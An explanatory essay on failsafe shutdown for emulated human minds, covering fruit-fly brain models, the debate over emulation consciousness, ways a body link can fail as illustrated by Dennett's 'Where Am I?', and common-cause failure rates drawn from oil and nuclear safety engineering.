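# Failsafe shutdown for emulated minds, and what follows if it fails

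## What is an emulated mind, and what can be switched off?

An emulated mind is a mind produced by software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain. An emulation of a person's brain is also called an upload. Nobody has made one. If somebody does, the program running an uploaded person's brain could lose its connection to the body, cutting off sight, hearing, touch and movement all at once. A switch designed to stop the program when this happens could also fail. The emulated brain would then keep running, and the person, if there is one, would have no way to move, speak or ask for help.

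There are no cases of a failed shutdown of an emulated mind to study, so the evidence comes only by analogy, from philosophy, neuroscience (much of it on small animals) and the engineering of safety systems in other fields. A handful of computer models of a fly's brain do exist, one of them joined to a simulated body. They are a long way from a person, but they have most of the parts that matter for shutdown.

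### Emulation, simulation and the parts of the system

Calling something an emulation is a stronger claim than calling it a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that it has none.

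Nobody knows how detailed "some chosen level" must be. Copying the neurons and their connections may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment and, in the meantime, set minimum requirements, though a model that meets them may still be a bad copy. On the website for their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they ask that a minimal emulation cover roughly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the connections, include different types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a single electrical point, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

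A working emulation needs a brain model and a substitute for the body, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world. The body link carries sensations from this body to the brain model and commands back. All of this runs on a host, meaning the computers, the power supply and the system software. Supervising software starts and stops the brain model, saves copies of it and checks for faults. A failsafe, a mechanism meant to bring the emulation to a safe state when something goes wrong, would normally be part of the supervising software, though it could also be a separate device.

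The company Eon Systems has built a loop of this kind for a fruit fly, described in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). When the virtual fly's leg touches sugar, the program activates the taste neurons that would respond to sugar in a real fly. It then runs the brain model forward by 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few output cells, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. It turns that activity into simple instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". The simulated body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats, about 67 times per simulated second.

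Updating the brain, feeding it sensations and reading its commands are separate computations. If the sensations stop arriving and nothing reads the commands, the update can continue with blank input unless someone has programmed it to stop. The next section covers how this might happen in a larger system.

### What the fly models do

The brain in Eon's loop comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They started from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, that a large consortium had traced from electron microscope images of a fly's brain. Their model has 127,400 neurons, and each is about as simple as a model neuron can be. It has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. When neuron *j* fires, the voltage of neuron *i*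 shifts by

*w* × *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>

where *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* is inhibitory, and *w* is one constant for the whole brain. That constant is the only free parameter. The other values come from the map or from earlier measurements and models.

The model works better than one might expect. When Shiu and colleagues made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the wiring. They then used the model to predict which of 106 cell types would make the proboscis extend, and tested the predictions by activating each type with light in living flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to extend the proboscis did so, as did four of the 95 predicted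 not to.

That makes 101 right out of 106, or 95%, which somewhat overstates how well the model did. Most of these cell types have no effect on the proboscis, so anyone who guessed "no" every time would have got 92 right. A better measure is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect and wrongly flagged one other. This is still impressive for a model with one free parameter. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* goes well beyond this result in claiming that the model predicted the simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, since the test covered only one movement.

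Two of the fly model's simplifications matter for an off-switch. It leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. It also gives neurons a baseline firing rate of zero, so the model is silent without input, whereas a living brain is active even without stimulation. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce that activity, so we can't assume that disconnecting it from input would silence it.

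In March 2026 Eon announced that it had given this brain a body. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out at the time that the brain model had been public since 2024 and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

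Eon claims much less in its technical account than in the posts. The fly walks using controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate a real fly's gait, which came with NeuroMechFly, a published model of a fly body with 87 joints. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect speed or turning. The visual activity shown in the video barely influences what the fly does, and Eon calls it "decorative". Hunger, learning and hormones are mostly absent.

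Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* makes the sharpest objection. It argues that because the body already has controllers for walking and grooming, almost any signal that triggers the right one at the right moment will make it look like a fly. Replacing the connectome with a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Andregg answered that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, so the word "upload" no longer distinguishes anything. It seems right that the video is no evidence of an upload. Eon did close a loop, but only in the sense that signals go around it, and the demonstration can't show how much the brain model contributes.

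One obvious gap in Eon's system is that it has no ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated leg movements. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map that includes the cord. On September 3, Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced another, of a male fly, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the largest brain map to date. A preprint on the male map had been available since October 2025. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as a finished map of the central brain, the optic lobes and the nerve cord of a single animal. Modellers can now try to replace the borrowed walking controllers with the fly's own circuits.

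The maps also make it harder to separate mind from body. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the June team found that what the fly does is often controlled by local circuits in the body parts involved, rather than by a single command centre in the brain. The boundary between an emulated brain and its body link is therefore partly the designer's choice. Cutting the system at the neck leaves a different creature running than cutting it at the muscles.

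Within days of the male map's release, people were posting videos of a fly brain playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom, and one commenter worried that they were torturing it. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most of them do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible, trainable program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome itself by training, and in those cases the behavior comes from the training rather than the map. A more general problem is that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes to arrive, or the electrical properties of the cells at either end.

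Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because getting a complete loop to work in an intact connectome is, as he puts it, still a research-grade problem. The second claim may well be true, but missing physiology can't establish it without some view of what consciousness requires.

### How far off a human emulation is

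Mapping of the human brain has hardly started. The largest piece mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 16,000 cells in it, of which human proofreaders have fully checked 104. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on fish larvae. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost would probably be higher, because mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

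Computing power is a smaller obstacle than brain data. A human-scale model would need roughly 10 quintillion operations a second and one to three petabytes of working memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Researchers have already run heavily simplified models approaching that scale on large clusters as feasibility tests, but those models lack data from an actual brain.

Mapping can in principle scale up, because the tissue is dead and can be scanned slowly. Recording activity in a living brain is harder. No one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the nervous system in a tiny worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. They propose using small animals to learn how structure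 determines function, then applying the rule to large ones. In a human emulation made this way, the function of most cells would be inferred from structure. Its makers would have only a sparse record of the original brain's activity to check it against, which would be a problem if they later had to judge whether a silent emulation was suffering.

Estimates of when brains will be emulated are imprecise. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away", but one of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so this estimate is hardly independent of it. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and says that mice and humans will take an enormous investment. Eon, which needs investors, said in March 2026 that it would emulate a mouse within two years. Its fly emulation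 still relies on a leg simulation developed elsewhere, and a mouse has 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly.

### Would anyone be there?

Philosophers dispute whether even a perfect emulation would be conscious, and no available experiment could settle it. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, worry and the wish for it to stop. An emulation reproduces those causal relations, so on this view it has the pain. David Chalmers has defended the idea by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe that their experience could fade away without their noticing. The main rival view ties consciousness to the physical material or structure of a brain. John Searle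 compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which doesn't make anything wet. Someone who agrees with Searle could accept that the person with chips stays conscious, since the chips sit where the neurons sat and physically affect one another as neurons do, and still deny that a program on an ordinary computer is conscious. The disagreement is over whether experience is like wetness, which a model only describes, or like arithmetic, which a machine performs by modelling it.

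In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and neighbouring fields. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. They expected machine-learning systems to have it first, and gave a 50% chance of some digital mind existing by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already find the idea plausible, so the 90% should not be taken as the view of philosophers or neuroscientists in general. It does show that the possibility has serious support among people who have thought about it. That may be enough to matter for the design of an off-switch, because a designer who wrongly assumes that an emulation has no subjective experience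 has no reason to build a good one.

### Five things "switching off" can mean

"Shutting down" an emulation can mean slowing, sedating or pausing it, returning it to an earlier state, or destroying it.

| Operation | What happens to the running brain model | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | It runs at a lower speed | The same mind, still running |
| Sedating | It runs on, with its activity changed as an anaesthetic would change it | The same mind, still running, perhaps without experience |
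| Pausing | It halts, and the host keeps its full state | A mind that can resume exactly where it stopped |
| Restoring a checkpoint | A copy of its state from some earlier moment replaces it | The mind as it was at that moment |
| Deleting | The host destroys its state and every checkpoint | Nothing that could resume |

Sedation sounds like the kindest option but may be the hardest to build. An anaesthetic acts on particular receptors and channels in the brain. If the emulation leaves those out, as today's fly model leaves out neuromodulation, a simulated drug has nothing to act on. A designer could reduce the neurons' activity directly, but would need to know which pattern of activity amounts to unconsciousness. A mistake could leave the person awake but unable to respond, like someone whose body link has stopped working.

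Pausing an emulation requires saving its state, which is large at human scale. If the emulation fills two petabytes of memory and the host can write one terabyte a second to permanent storage, saving it takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes, so a sudden cut leaves only the last checkpoint. Everything the person lived through since then is lost, and if there was no checkpoint, the cut deletes the person. Deliberately restoring an earlier checkpoint also erases everything since it was made, unless someone first saves the current state. In that case, two versions of one person exist, and someone has to decide what to do with the version that was replaced. These technical differences don't settle how much pausing and deleting differ morally.

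Slowing makes sense only in terms of subjective time, the time that passes inside the emulation. It equals clock time multiplied by the emulation's speed relative to a biological brain. Suppose an emulation runs at 100 times biological speed and its body link fails at midnight. If an engineer notices at eight in the morning, 800 hours of subjective time have passed, or about 33 days.

8 hours × 100 = 800 hours, or about 33 days

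If an emulation runs 100 times faster than a brain and the engineer arrives a night late, the person inside experiences more than a month without a body. Slowing the emulation does not end the ordeal, but the person experiences less of it before someone arrives. The factor of 100 is an assumption about later hardware. Even simplified models of mammalian brains are hard to run in real time on today's machines, so the first emulations may well run slower than a brain. The person would then experience the engineer's delay as less than a night.

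Whichever operation the switch performs, it can go wrong in two ways. It can fail on demand, which means it doesn't work when needed, as in the accident at the start of this section. Or it can produce a spurious stop, which means it fires when nothing is wrong. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A switch that fires at the first lost signal will rarely leave anyone stranded, but it will also stop people because of a loose cable. How much a spurious stop matters depends on which operation the switch triggers. A person paused by mistake loses some clock time and perhaps misses an appointment, so a designer can let the switch trigger a pause on weak evidence, but no one can reverse a mistaken deletion.

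## How could an emulated mind lose its body and keep running?

Philosophers were thinking about this accident long before anyone had a brain model to run. The first full account is probably *Where Am I?* (1978), a short story by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He credited the idea of a brain kept alive without a body to Gilbert Harman, who had put a brief version in a book five years earlier. Dennett's story is a thought experiment about where a person is when his brain and body are in different places, so it isn't evidence of how likely such accidents are. But it describes two of them in some detail, and the second is much harder to notice from outside than the first.

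### Cut off under Tulsa

In the story, the Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead stuck a mile underground near Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his, keep it alive in a vat in Houston and connect it to his body by radio, with a pair of transceivers for every nerve they cut. He sees, hears and moves much as before.

The radio links start to fail while he is under Tulsa. He goes deaf first, and blames his earphones until he taps his helmet and hears nothing. He can still speak and starts telling Houston what has happened, but his voice fails mid-sentence. Then his right hand goes limp, and a few minutes later he goes blind. When the last link breaks, he has no contact with his body, and it takes him several anxious minutes to realize that he is now, in effect, a brain in Houston.

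He panics, but the technicians soon sedate him. He wakes to Brahms, which they are feeding straight into his auditory nerve, and then hears the project director explain what went wrong. He sleeps for most of a year while they find him a new body.

Dennett was lucky that his links failed one at a time, because he could get out half a sentence of warning to people who were already listening. His rescuers also had a drug that worked on his brain and a spare way to get sound into it. If one program carries all of an emulation's sensations and commands, a crash would cut them all off at once, before the emulation could warn anyone.

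### The twin nobody knew about

Back in Houston with his new body, Dennett switches off the transmitter that carries his brain's commands, and nothing happens. The technicians explain that before the first operation they built a computer duplicate of his brain, called Hubert, which processes information the same way and at the same speed. They gave Hubert the same signals as the brain and compared their commands for weeks without finding a difference. Hubert is now running the body. A master switch selects which one is in control, and when Dennett flips it back and forth he notices only the click.

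Dennett worries that someone will detach the spare and leave it without a body. At his request, the technicians lock the connections and put fail-safe devices on the brain's life support and on Hubert's power supply. He carries the master switch and tries it every few months, but only among friends, because if the other channel had failed, he would still sense everything his body did but couldn't move it to switch back.

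At the end of Daniel Dennett's "Where Am I?", the narrator stands before an audience and flips the switch that transfers control of his body between his brain and Hubert, a computer copy of it. A different mind starts speaking through his mouth. Two weeks earlier, the brain and Hubert had drifted slightly out of step, and each small difference had led to a larger one. The mind whose commands weren't reaching the body could feel, see and hear everything the body did, but couldn't call for help. "YOU DIDN'T EVEN KNOW I EXISTED!" it tells the narrator. The narrator has now lost control of the body, and neither mind knows which of them is the program.

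A mind can lose control of its body without noticing. The helpless twin had lost control well before those two weeks, but while both brains issued the same commands, the body did what he intended, so he believed he was moving it.

If anything, the fail-safe devices made things worse. They were built on the assumption that a mind is safe as long as it is running, so they protected the power and life support and kept the trapped twin running too. The technicians could have caught the problem on the first day with a test they already had, comparing the two sets of commands, but nothing in the story suggests that they kept doing this. The problem came to light only when Dennett tried the switch. If he did that every three months, a twin who fell out of sync at a random moment would wait about six weeks on average, so two weeks was a short wait.

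The first accident may have had a second victim. While Dennett was disembodied, the technicians kept the input and activity of Hubert, a computer program, parallel with the brain's. If Hubert was conscious, he went through the same panic, and Dennett doesn't explain how the technicians sedated the program.

### Ways the body link can fail

Under Tulsa, Dennett lost both sensation from his body and control of it, while his twin lost only control. When sensations stop arriving, the software at the brain's end also has to replace them, and the replacement changes both what the mind can do and what outsiders can see.

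| Fault | What the mind can still do | What an outside observer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensations lost, commands working | Speak and move without sensing the result | A clumsy body that can report the fault |
| Commands lost, sensations working | Follow what happens, but not respond | A limp body, or a normal one if something else controls it |
| Both lost | Think, at most | A limp or missing body, and a host that is still busy |
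| Silence in place of sensations | Speak and move, and perhaps recognise that its senses have gone | A clumsy body, and a blank signal that a monitor could detect |
| Noise in place of sensations | Speak and move, with false signals to mislead it | Erratic movement, and a link that looks busy |
| Last sensations repeated | Speak and move in a scene that never changes | A body that misjudges its surroundings, and data that look plausible |
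| Delay too long for control | Think, talk slowly and make slow movements | A body that overshoots and stumbles |

If an emulation can neither command its body nor receive sensations, the body does nothing, so silence, noise and repetition look much the same from outside, though they may be very different for the mind.

Losing sensations alone is probably the easiest fault to rescue someone from, provided somebody is within earshot, because the person can say what is wrong. If the body stops receiving commands, the person can no longer do this. What the body does then depends on how it handles missing commands, a design choice that control engineers know well. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared treating a missing command as zero with repeating the last command received. He scored each rule with a standard measure that penalises both deviation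 from the target and the effort spent on correcting it. Neither rule was always better, even for very simple systems.

Schenato studied how well a machine performs, so his result doesn't show which rule is better for a mind. The two rules would look very different to an observer, though. Under the zero rule, a robot that gets its commands directly from the brain would stop driving its joints when the link fails. Under the hold rule, a robot whose last command was "walk forward" would keep walking, and for a while it would look as if somebody were still in control.

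*Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses* (2016) analyses a system in which a machine sends measurements to a controller and receives commands in return. The machine detects a failed exchange when no command arrives. The missing command doesn't show which message was lost, because the controller needs a measurement before it can send a command. Messages can be lost by accident or blocked on purpose by attackers, and a mind in the controller's place would be equally cut off in both cases.

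Software for joining brain models to bodies already exists, so the choice between silence and repetition is a practical one. One example is the Neurorobotics Platform, which came out of the European Human Brain Project. *Evaluating Muscle Synergies with EMG Data and Physics Simulation* (2022) describes it as synchronising a simulator of spiking neurons with a physics simulator that handles robots or muscle-driven bodies. Its users run small networks, not minds, but the connection between brain and body is of the same kind.

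According to the Neurorobotics Platform's *Computational Graph* page, a component that relays messages keeps the last one by default when it receives nothing new, but users can set it to pass on an empty value instead. The page recommends keeping the last message when it describes a continuing state, such as the position of a robot's joint, and clearing it when it describes a single event, such as a camera detecting a new object. Both recommendations make sense for a robot, but keeping the last message could be cruel to an emulated person. If their robot body breaks in a fall, the last message it sends may report the impact, and the person could keep feeling it.

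Another setting makes the component resend its last message every cycle, so that a robot receives commands at a steady rate. With this setting on, a monitor that only counts messages would register normal traffic even if the original sender had stopped running hours earlier.

Living sensory nerves are active even at rest, and a healthy person sitting still in the dark gets a good deal of input from muscles, skin and inner ear. No brain has ever received a string of zeros from its body, so a designer who wants to imitate darkness and stillness has to simulate the signals that nerves send in those conditions.

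Signal delay can ruin a mind's control of its body even when nothing is broken. Dennett's narrator can't follow a moving object with his eyes once his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, and he blames the speed of light. A long enough delay could cause this, but a few miles is far too short a distance. Light covers five miles in about 27 microseconds, thousands of times less than a person's eyes take to start following something. Even between Houston and Tulsa, about 700 kilometres apart, light would make the round trip in only 5 milliseconds.

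That changes if the emulation runs faster than a brain. At 100 times biological speed, the same round trip takes half a second of subjective time.

5 milliseconds × 100 = 500 milliseconds

Nobody balances well using information that is half a second old. Speeding up an emulation makes any fixed delay in the link to its robot body longer from its perspective, so an operator could take away its control of the body even while every part of the link was working to specification. Processing adds delay too. Eon Systems warn that their emulated fly's 15-millisecond cycle may be too slow for some behaviours even at normal speed.

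### Why the brain model doesn't stop by itself

A brain simulation is a rule applied over and over. ImperialViolet's *why you should believe john* (2007), a post on a personal blog, describes it as a function that takes the brain's present state and some input, and produces the next state along with some output. In symbols,

(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *y*<sub>*t*</sub>) = *F*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

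where *s* is the state of the brain model, *x* is what comes in from the senses and *y* is what goes out to the muscles. The function needs some value for *x*, but zero will do, and so will the last value it had. Nothing in it requires anyone to read *y*. The fly brain ran without a body before Eon gave it one.

Whether the computer keeps running the brain after the body crashes depends on how the designers connected the two programs. In the Neurorobotics Platform, the brain simulator and the physics simulator are separate processes, and each can run on its own machine. The platform can coordinate them in two ways, which respond very differently when the simulated body crashes.

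One way to run a brain and body together is in lockstep, which is the default. The Neurorobotics Platform's *Simulation Loop* page describes a central program that, at each tick, waits for every simulator due at that tick to finish, then exchanges their data and moves the clock on. The whole simulation is blocked until they have all finished, so if the body stalls, the brain soon stalls too. The program checks for a time limit only after the wait, so as the steps are written, a body that hung for a year would freeze the brain for a year.

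For an emulated person this would be a lucky accident. As ImperialViolet points out, a computer can set a brain simulation aside for a few hundred milliseconds, do other work and return to it without changing the computation. The same reasoning applies to a pause of a year. The person is paused as long as the power stays on, although nobody decided to pause them. An outright crash is less predictable, because the central program then raises an error, and what happens to the brain model depends on the code written to handle that error.

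The other way is to let each simulator run by its own clock. The Neurorobotics Platform's *Executing Engines Asynchronously and in Real-time with the Event Loop* page describes how each simulator picks up whatever messages have arrived, advances by a fixed step (a hundredth of a second unless the user changes it), sends out its results and repeats. A setting can stop it after a given time, but the default is zero, which means never. The page doesn't cover the body simulator crashing, but nothing in the procedure would then stop the brain simulator, which would carry on with old or empty messages.

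The platform's developers suggest this second mode for real robots. They recommend building and testing an experiment in lockstep, moving it to the free-running mode, and only then replacing the simulated body with a physical one. A robot that has started to fall will keep falling during a slow computation, whereas a simulated world can be paused until the computation finishes.

The risk depends partly on the kind of body. Someone with a robot body almost certainly needs a brain model that runs on its own clock, and that model will keep running after the body fails unless its designers make it stop. If someone lives alone in a simulated world, the brain model could run in lockstep with the world and freeze when it freezes. But if thousands of people shared that world, its operators would be unlikely to let one person's crash freeze everyone else, and they would probably let each brain run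 separately. The platform's lockstep default is therefore reassuring only for small experiments.

### Would anybody be that careless?

A software engineer who had hoped for decades to be uploaded explained on an online forum why he was having doubts. During a severe migraine attack, he had lost his sight, his hearing and the ability to move. Afterwards he kept imagining an upload in the same condition, running on a server without a body, and the thought frightened him badly. He pictured his children starting the program out of love, with good backups for the data and the power, but nobody checking whether he could see or hear. He wrote that new systems have bugs and that he expected to be among the first people to use this one.

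People who replied urged him to get treatment for the fear and told him he had plenty of time to decide. That advice seems right. If uploading ever becomes possible, people will know far more by then about how it goes wrong. His distress deserved attention whether or not the engineering worry was sound.

One person asked why anybody would go to the trouble of running an upload and then not even try to talk to it. Someone else answered that the operators might be legally required to keep it running and not otherwise care, and compared this to how some care homes treat elderly people who can't look after themselves. The reply was that a law requiring people to run uploads, but not protecting the uploads' quality of life, would be so shortsighted that even the American legal system would probably avoid it.

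For the first human emulations, the sceptic has the stronger argument. The host would be one of the most expensive machines in the world, and its operators would be waiting anxiously for the emulation to say something, because a silent body would mean their whole project had failed. Carelessness is more plausible if emulations become cheap and numerous, or if the people who wanted a particular one die or run out of money.

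The care-home comparison also still holds despite the reply. A strict ban on deleting emulations, combined with unenforced welfare rules, would have the same effect as a law that ignored quality of life, and neglect happens in care homes even in countries that forbid it. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Visitors can see that a resident is neglected, whereas an emulation in a data centre looks like any other program. But software could check an emulation's body link every second at almost no cost, which no care home can do for its residents.

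I think the exchange misses something that Dennett's second accident makes clear, which is that the operators don't have to be careless.

His technicians locked the connections, added backup power and let him hold the switch. They missed the trapped twin because the body walked and talked normally, which gave them no reason to look.

A brain model can run without a body, and a body link can fail. The scenario's weakest assumption is that the fault would go unnoticed long enough to cause a long ordeal. That is unlikely if the body falls over in front of its operators, but much more likely if something else is moving the body or stale data keep the monitors from raising an alarm. For an emulation running at 100 times biological speed, the twin's two weeks would have lasted nearly four years.

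Two further assumptions don't depend on the operators. One is that a brain without a body continues to have organised experience, which is a question for neuroscience. The other is that the failsafe does nothing. If the failsafe shares a machine or a power supply with the body link, it may well fail when the link does.

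## Why might the off-switch fail at the same moment?

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables two or more parts that a designer expected to fail separately, as when a flood ruins both a generator and its backup. For an emulated mind, the two parts are the body link and the switch meant to stop the brain model when the link fails. The evidence on how often they might fail together comes from safety engineering, mainly from valves on oil installations, pumps in nuclear power stations and one satellite.

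### Multiplying two small numbers

Suppose that the body link fails 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that the switch fails once in every 1,000 demands. Both figures are invented for the example. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both happen together

0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 times a year

or once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose that one link loss in ten comes from something that also disables the switch, such as the crash of a computer that both depend on. In that tenth of cases the switch is certain to fail. In the rest it fails once in 1,000 demands, as before. Given that the link has failed, the chance that the switch fails too is

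0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

and the double failure happens about 0.01 times a year, or once a century. That is roughly 100 times as often.

Neither part has become worse. An engineer who tested the switch on an ordinary day would measure one failure in 1,000 in both cases, because the events that break the link don't happen on ordinary days.

A more reliable switch would hardly reduce the risk of a double failure, because nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause. Even if the switch failed only once in a million demands, the double failure would still happen about 0.01 times a year. If the shared cause accounted for one link loss in a hundred instead of one in ten, the risk would fall about ninefold.

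If each emulation lost its own link and switch together once a century, about ten people a year in a population of 1,000 would end up running without a body or a working switch. If the link and switch failed independently, it would be one person a decade.

### What other industries have measured

Safety engineers often describe this kind of dependence with a number, beta (β), the share of a component's failures that also affect its partner. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) splits a component's failure rate, λ, into (1 − β)λ for independent failures and βλ for failures with a shared cause.

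Engineers developed the model for backups. Suppose a designer adds a second, identical switch to the first, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they were independent, both would fail together once in a million. With a beta of 10%, the chance is

(0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. The second switch makes the system ten times safer, when the designer might have expected a thousand times.

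IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating beta. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the standard gives values of 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, such as sensors and valves. Exida's software for these calculations assumes 10% unless the user changes it. The title of the annex containing the method describes it as covering hardware-related failures, so it leaves out faulty software updates, a limitation that matters for emulations.

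Betas from the field can be higher. Hauge and colleagues worked with staff at six Norwegian oil and gas installations to review about 12,000 maintenance notifications. They focused on failures that would have stopped a safety device from working and that automatic checks had missed. They suggested betas from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook, and concluded that earlier predictions for systems with backups may have been too optimistic. Shared failures in certain groups of equipment ranged from none at some installations to an excessive share at others, so an average beta is a poor guide to any one site.

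The figures for American nuclear plants are lower. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a value of 0.02 for pairs of components, based on data from 1997 to 2015, down from 0.04 in data from 1991 to 2005. These values are shares of failure events, not of failed components, so they differ slightly from beta. At 0.02, out of 100 failure events in a pair, 98 disable one component and two disable both. Each component therefore fails about 51 times, including twice along with its partner, which makes beta about 4%.

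The oil and nuclear figures aren't strictly comparable either. Hauge and colleagues counted similar valves that failed from the same cause anywhere on an installation, even if they weren't backups for each other.

Shared failures in US plants have become so rare that they are now hard to study. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count about 33 a year from 1997 to 2001 and about three a year from 2017 to 2020. They warn that estimates will become more difficult as the data run out. The first operators of human emulations would have a worse version of this problem, since they would start with no data.

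The table puts some of these values into the earlier example, in place of one link loss in ten.

| Share of link losses that also disable the switch | Where a similar value appears | Double failures per year | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Full independence | 0.0001 | The same |
| 0.5% | Low end of the standard's range for programmable electronics | 0.0006 | 6 times as many |
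| 4% | Pairs of components in US nuclear plants | 0.0041 | 41 times as many |
| 10% | Top of the standard's range for field equipment | 0.0101 | 101 times as many |
| 20% | Fire dampers on Norwegian installations | 0.0201 | 201 times as many |

The beta model describes similar components, such as two valves of one type, which tend to fail in the same way because they have the same design, surroundings and maintenance. Applying it to a body link and a switch goes beyond that use, because they do different jobs and may share little except the computers they run on. The published betas may be too high if the link and switch run on separate machines, but far too low if both depend on the same machine, because every failure of that machine disables both.

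In the digital control systems of nuclear plants, one digital failure can disable several functions. Ma and colleagues want analysts to model that dependency explicitly rather than cover it with a general factor. For an emulation, this means working out exactly what the link and the switch share.

### What the link and the switch might share

A shared cause produces this accident only if it disables both the link and the switch but leaves the brain model running. A power loss across the whole host doesn't, because it stops the brain model too. But the link and the switch could easily fail while the brain model keeps running in a human-scale emulation, which would probably be spread across many machines that can fail separately.

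The simplest mistake is to send the stop command over the body link. A designer might do this to avoid building a second channel to the brain model, but the switch would then fail whenever the link did. In the worked example, its chance of failing would rise from 0.1009 to 1, and a person would be stranded every time the link failed, about once a decade.

A switch that the person has to trigger, by saying a word or pressing a button, fails in much the same way. Many people would want one because it leaves the decision to them, but it stops working when their commands no longer reach the body, which is when they need it most. Dennett's narrator carried the master switch himself, but whichever mind wasn't controlling his body couldn't use it.

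An automatic switch has to detect that the link has failed. It could use readings from the body, which the operators can already see, but these can be stale, and even accurate ones don't show whether the brain model is still running. The operators need to know that before they can decide that somebody is in trouble.

The link and the switch may also share a program. Programmers might reasonably put the code that checks for a broken link inside the program that runs the link, because that program can detect a missing message first. If that program crashes, the link and the monitoring both stop, but a brain model that runs on its own clock keeps running.

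Separate programs on one machine are only a little safer. A bug in the simulated body could gradually use up the machine's memory until the link and the switch both slow to a halt, while the brain model keeps running normally on other machines.

Separate machines can fail together if they depend on one power supply. Hauge and colleagues describe an installation where several emergency valves closed too slowly during a shutdown. All of these valves took their hydraulic power from one unit, which a crew had recently overhauled and flushed, probably leaving air in the lines. The valves had at first appeared to share a defect, but investigators looked further because the shutdown had happened during a fire. Anyone who counted the valves would have overestimated how many independent chances the plant had to shut itself down.

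Heat, smoke and water can also reach neighbouring machines. Ma and colleagues estimate that when motor-driven pumps installed in pairs fail to start, about 1% of failure events involve both pumps, rising to about 3.5% when the cause is environmental. Two computers in the same rack share the same surroundings, so a similar pattern seems likely, though the pump data can't give the exact percentages for computers.

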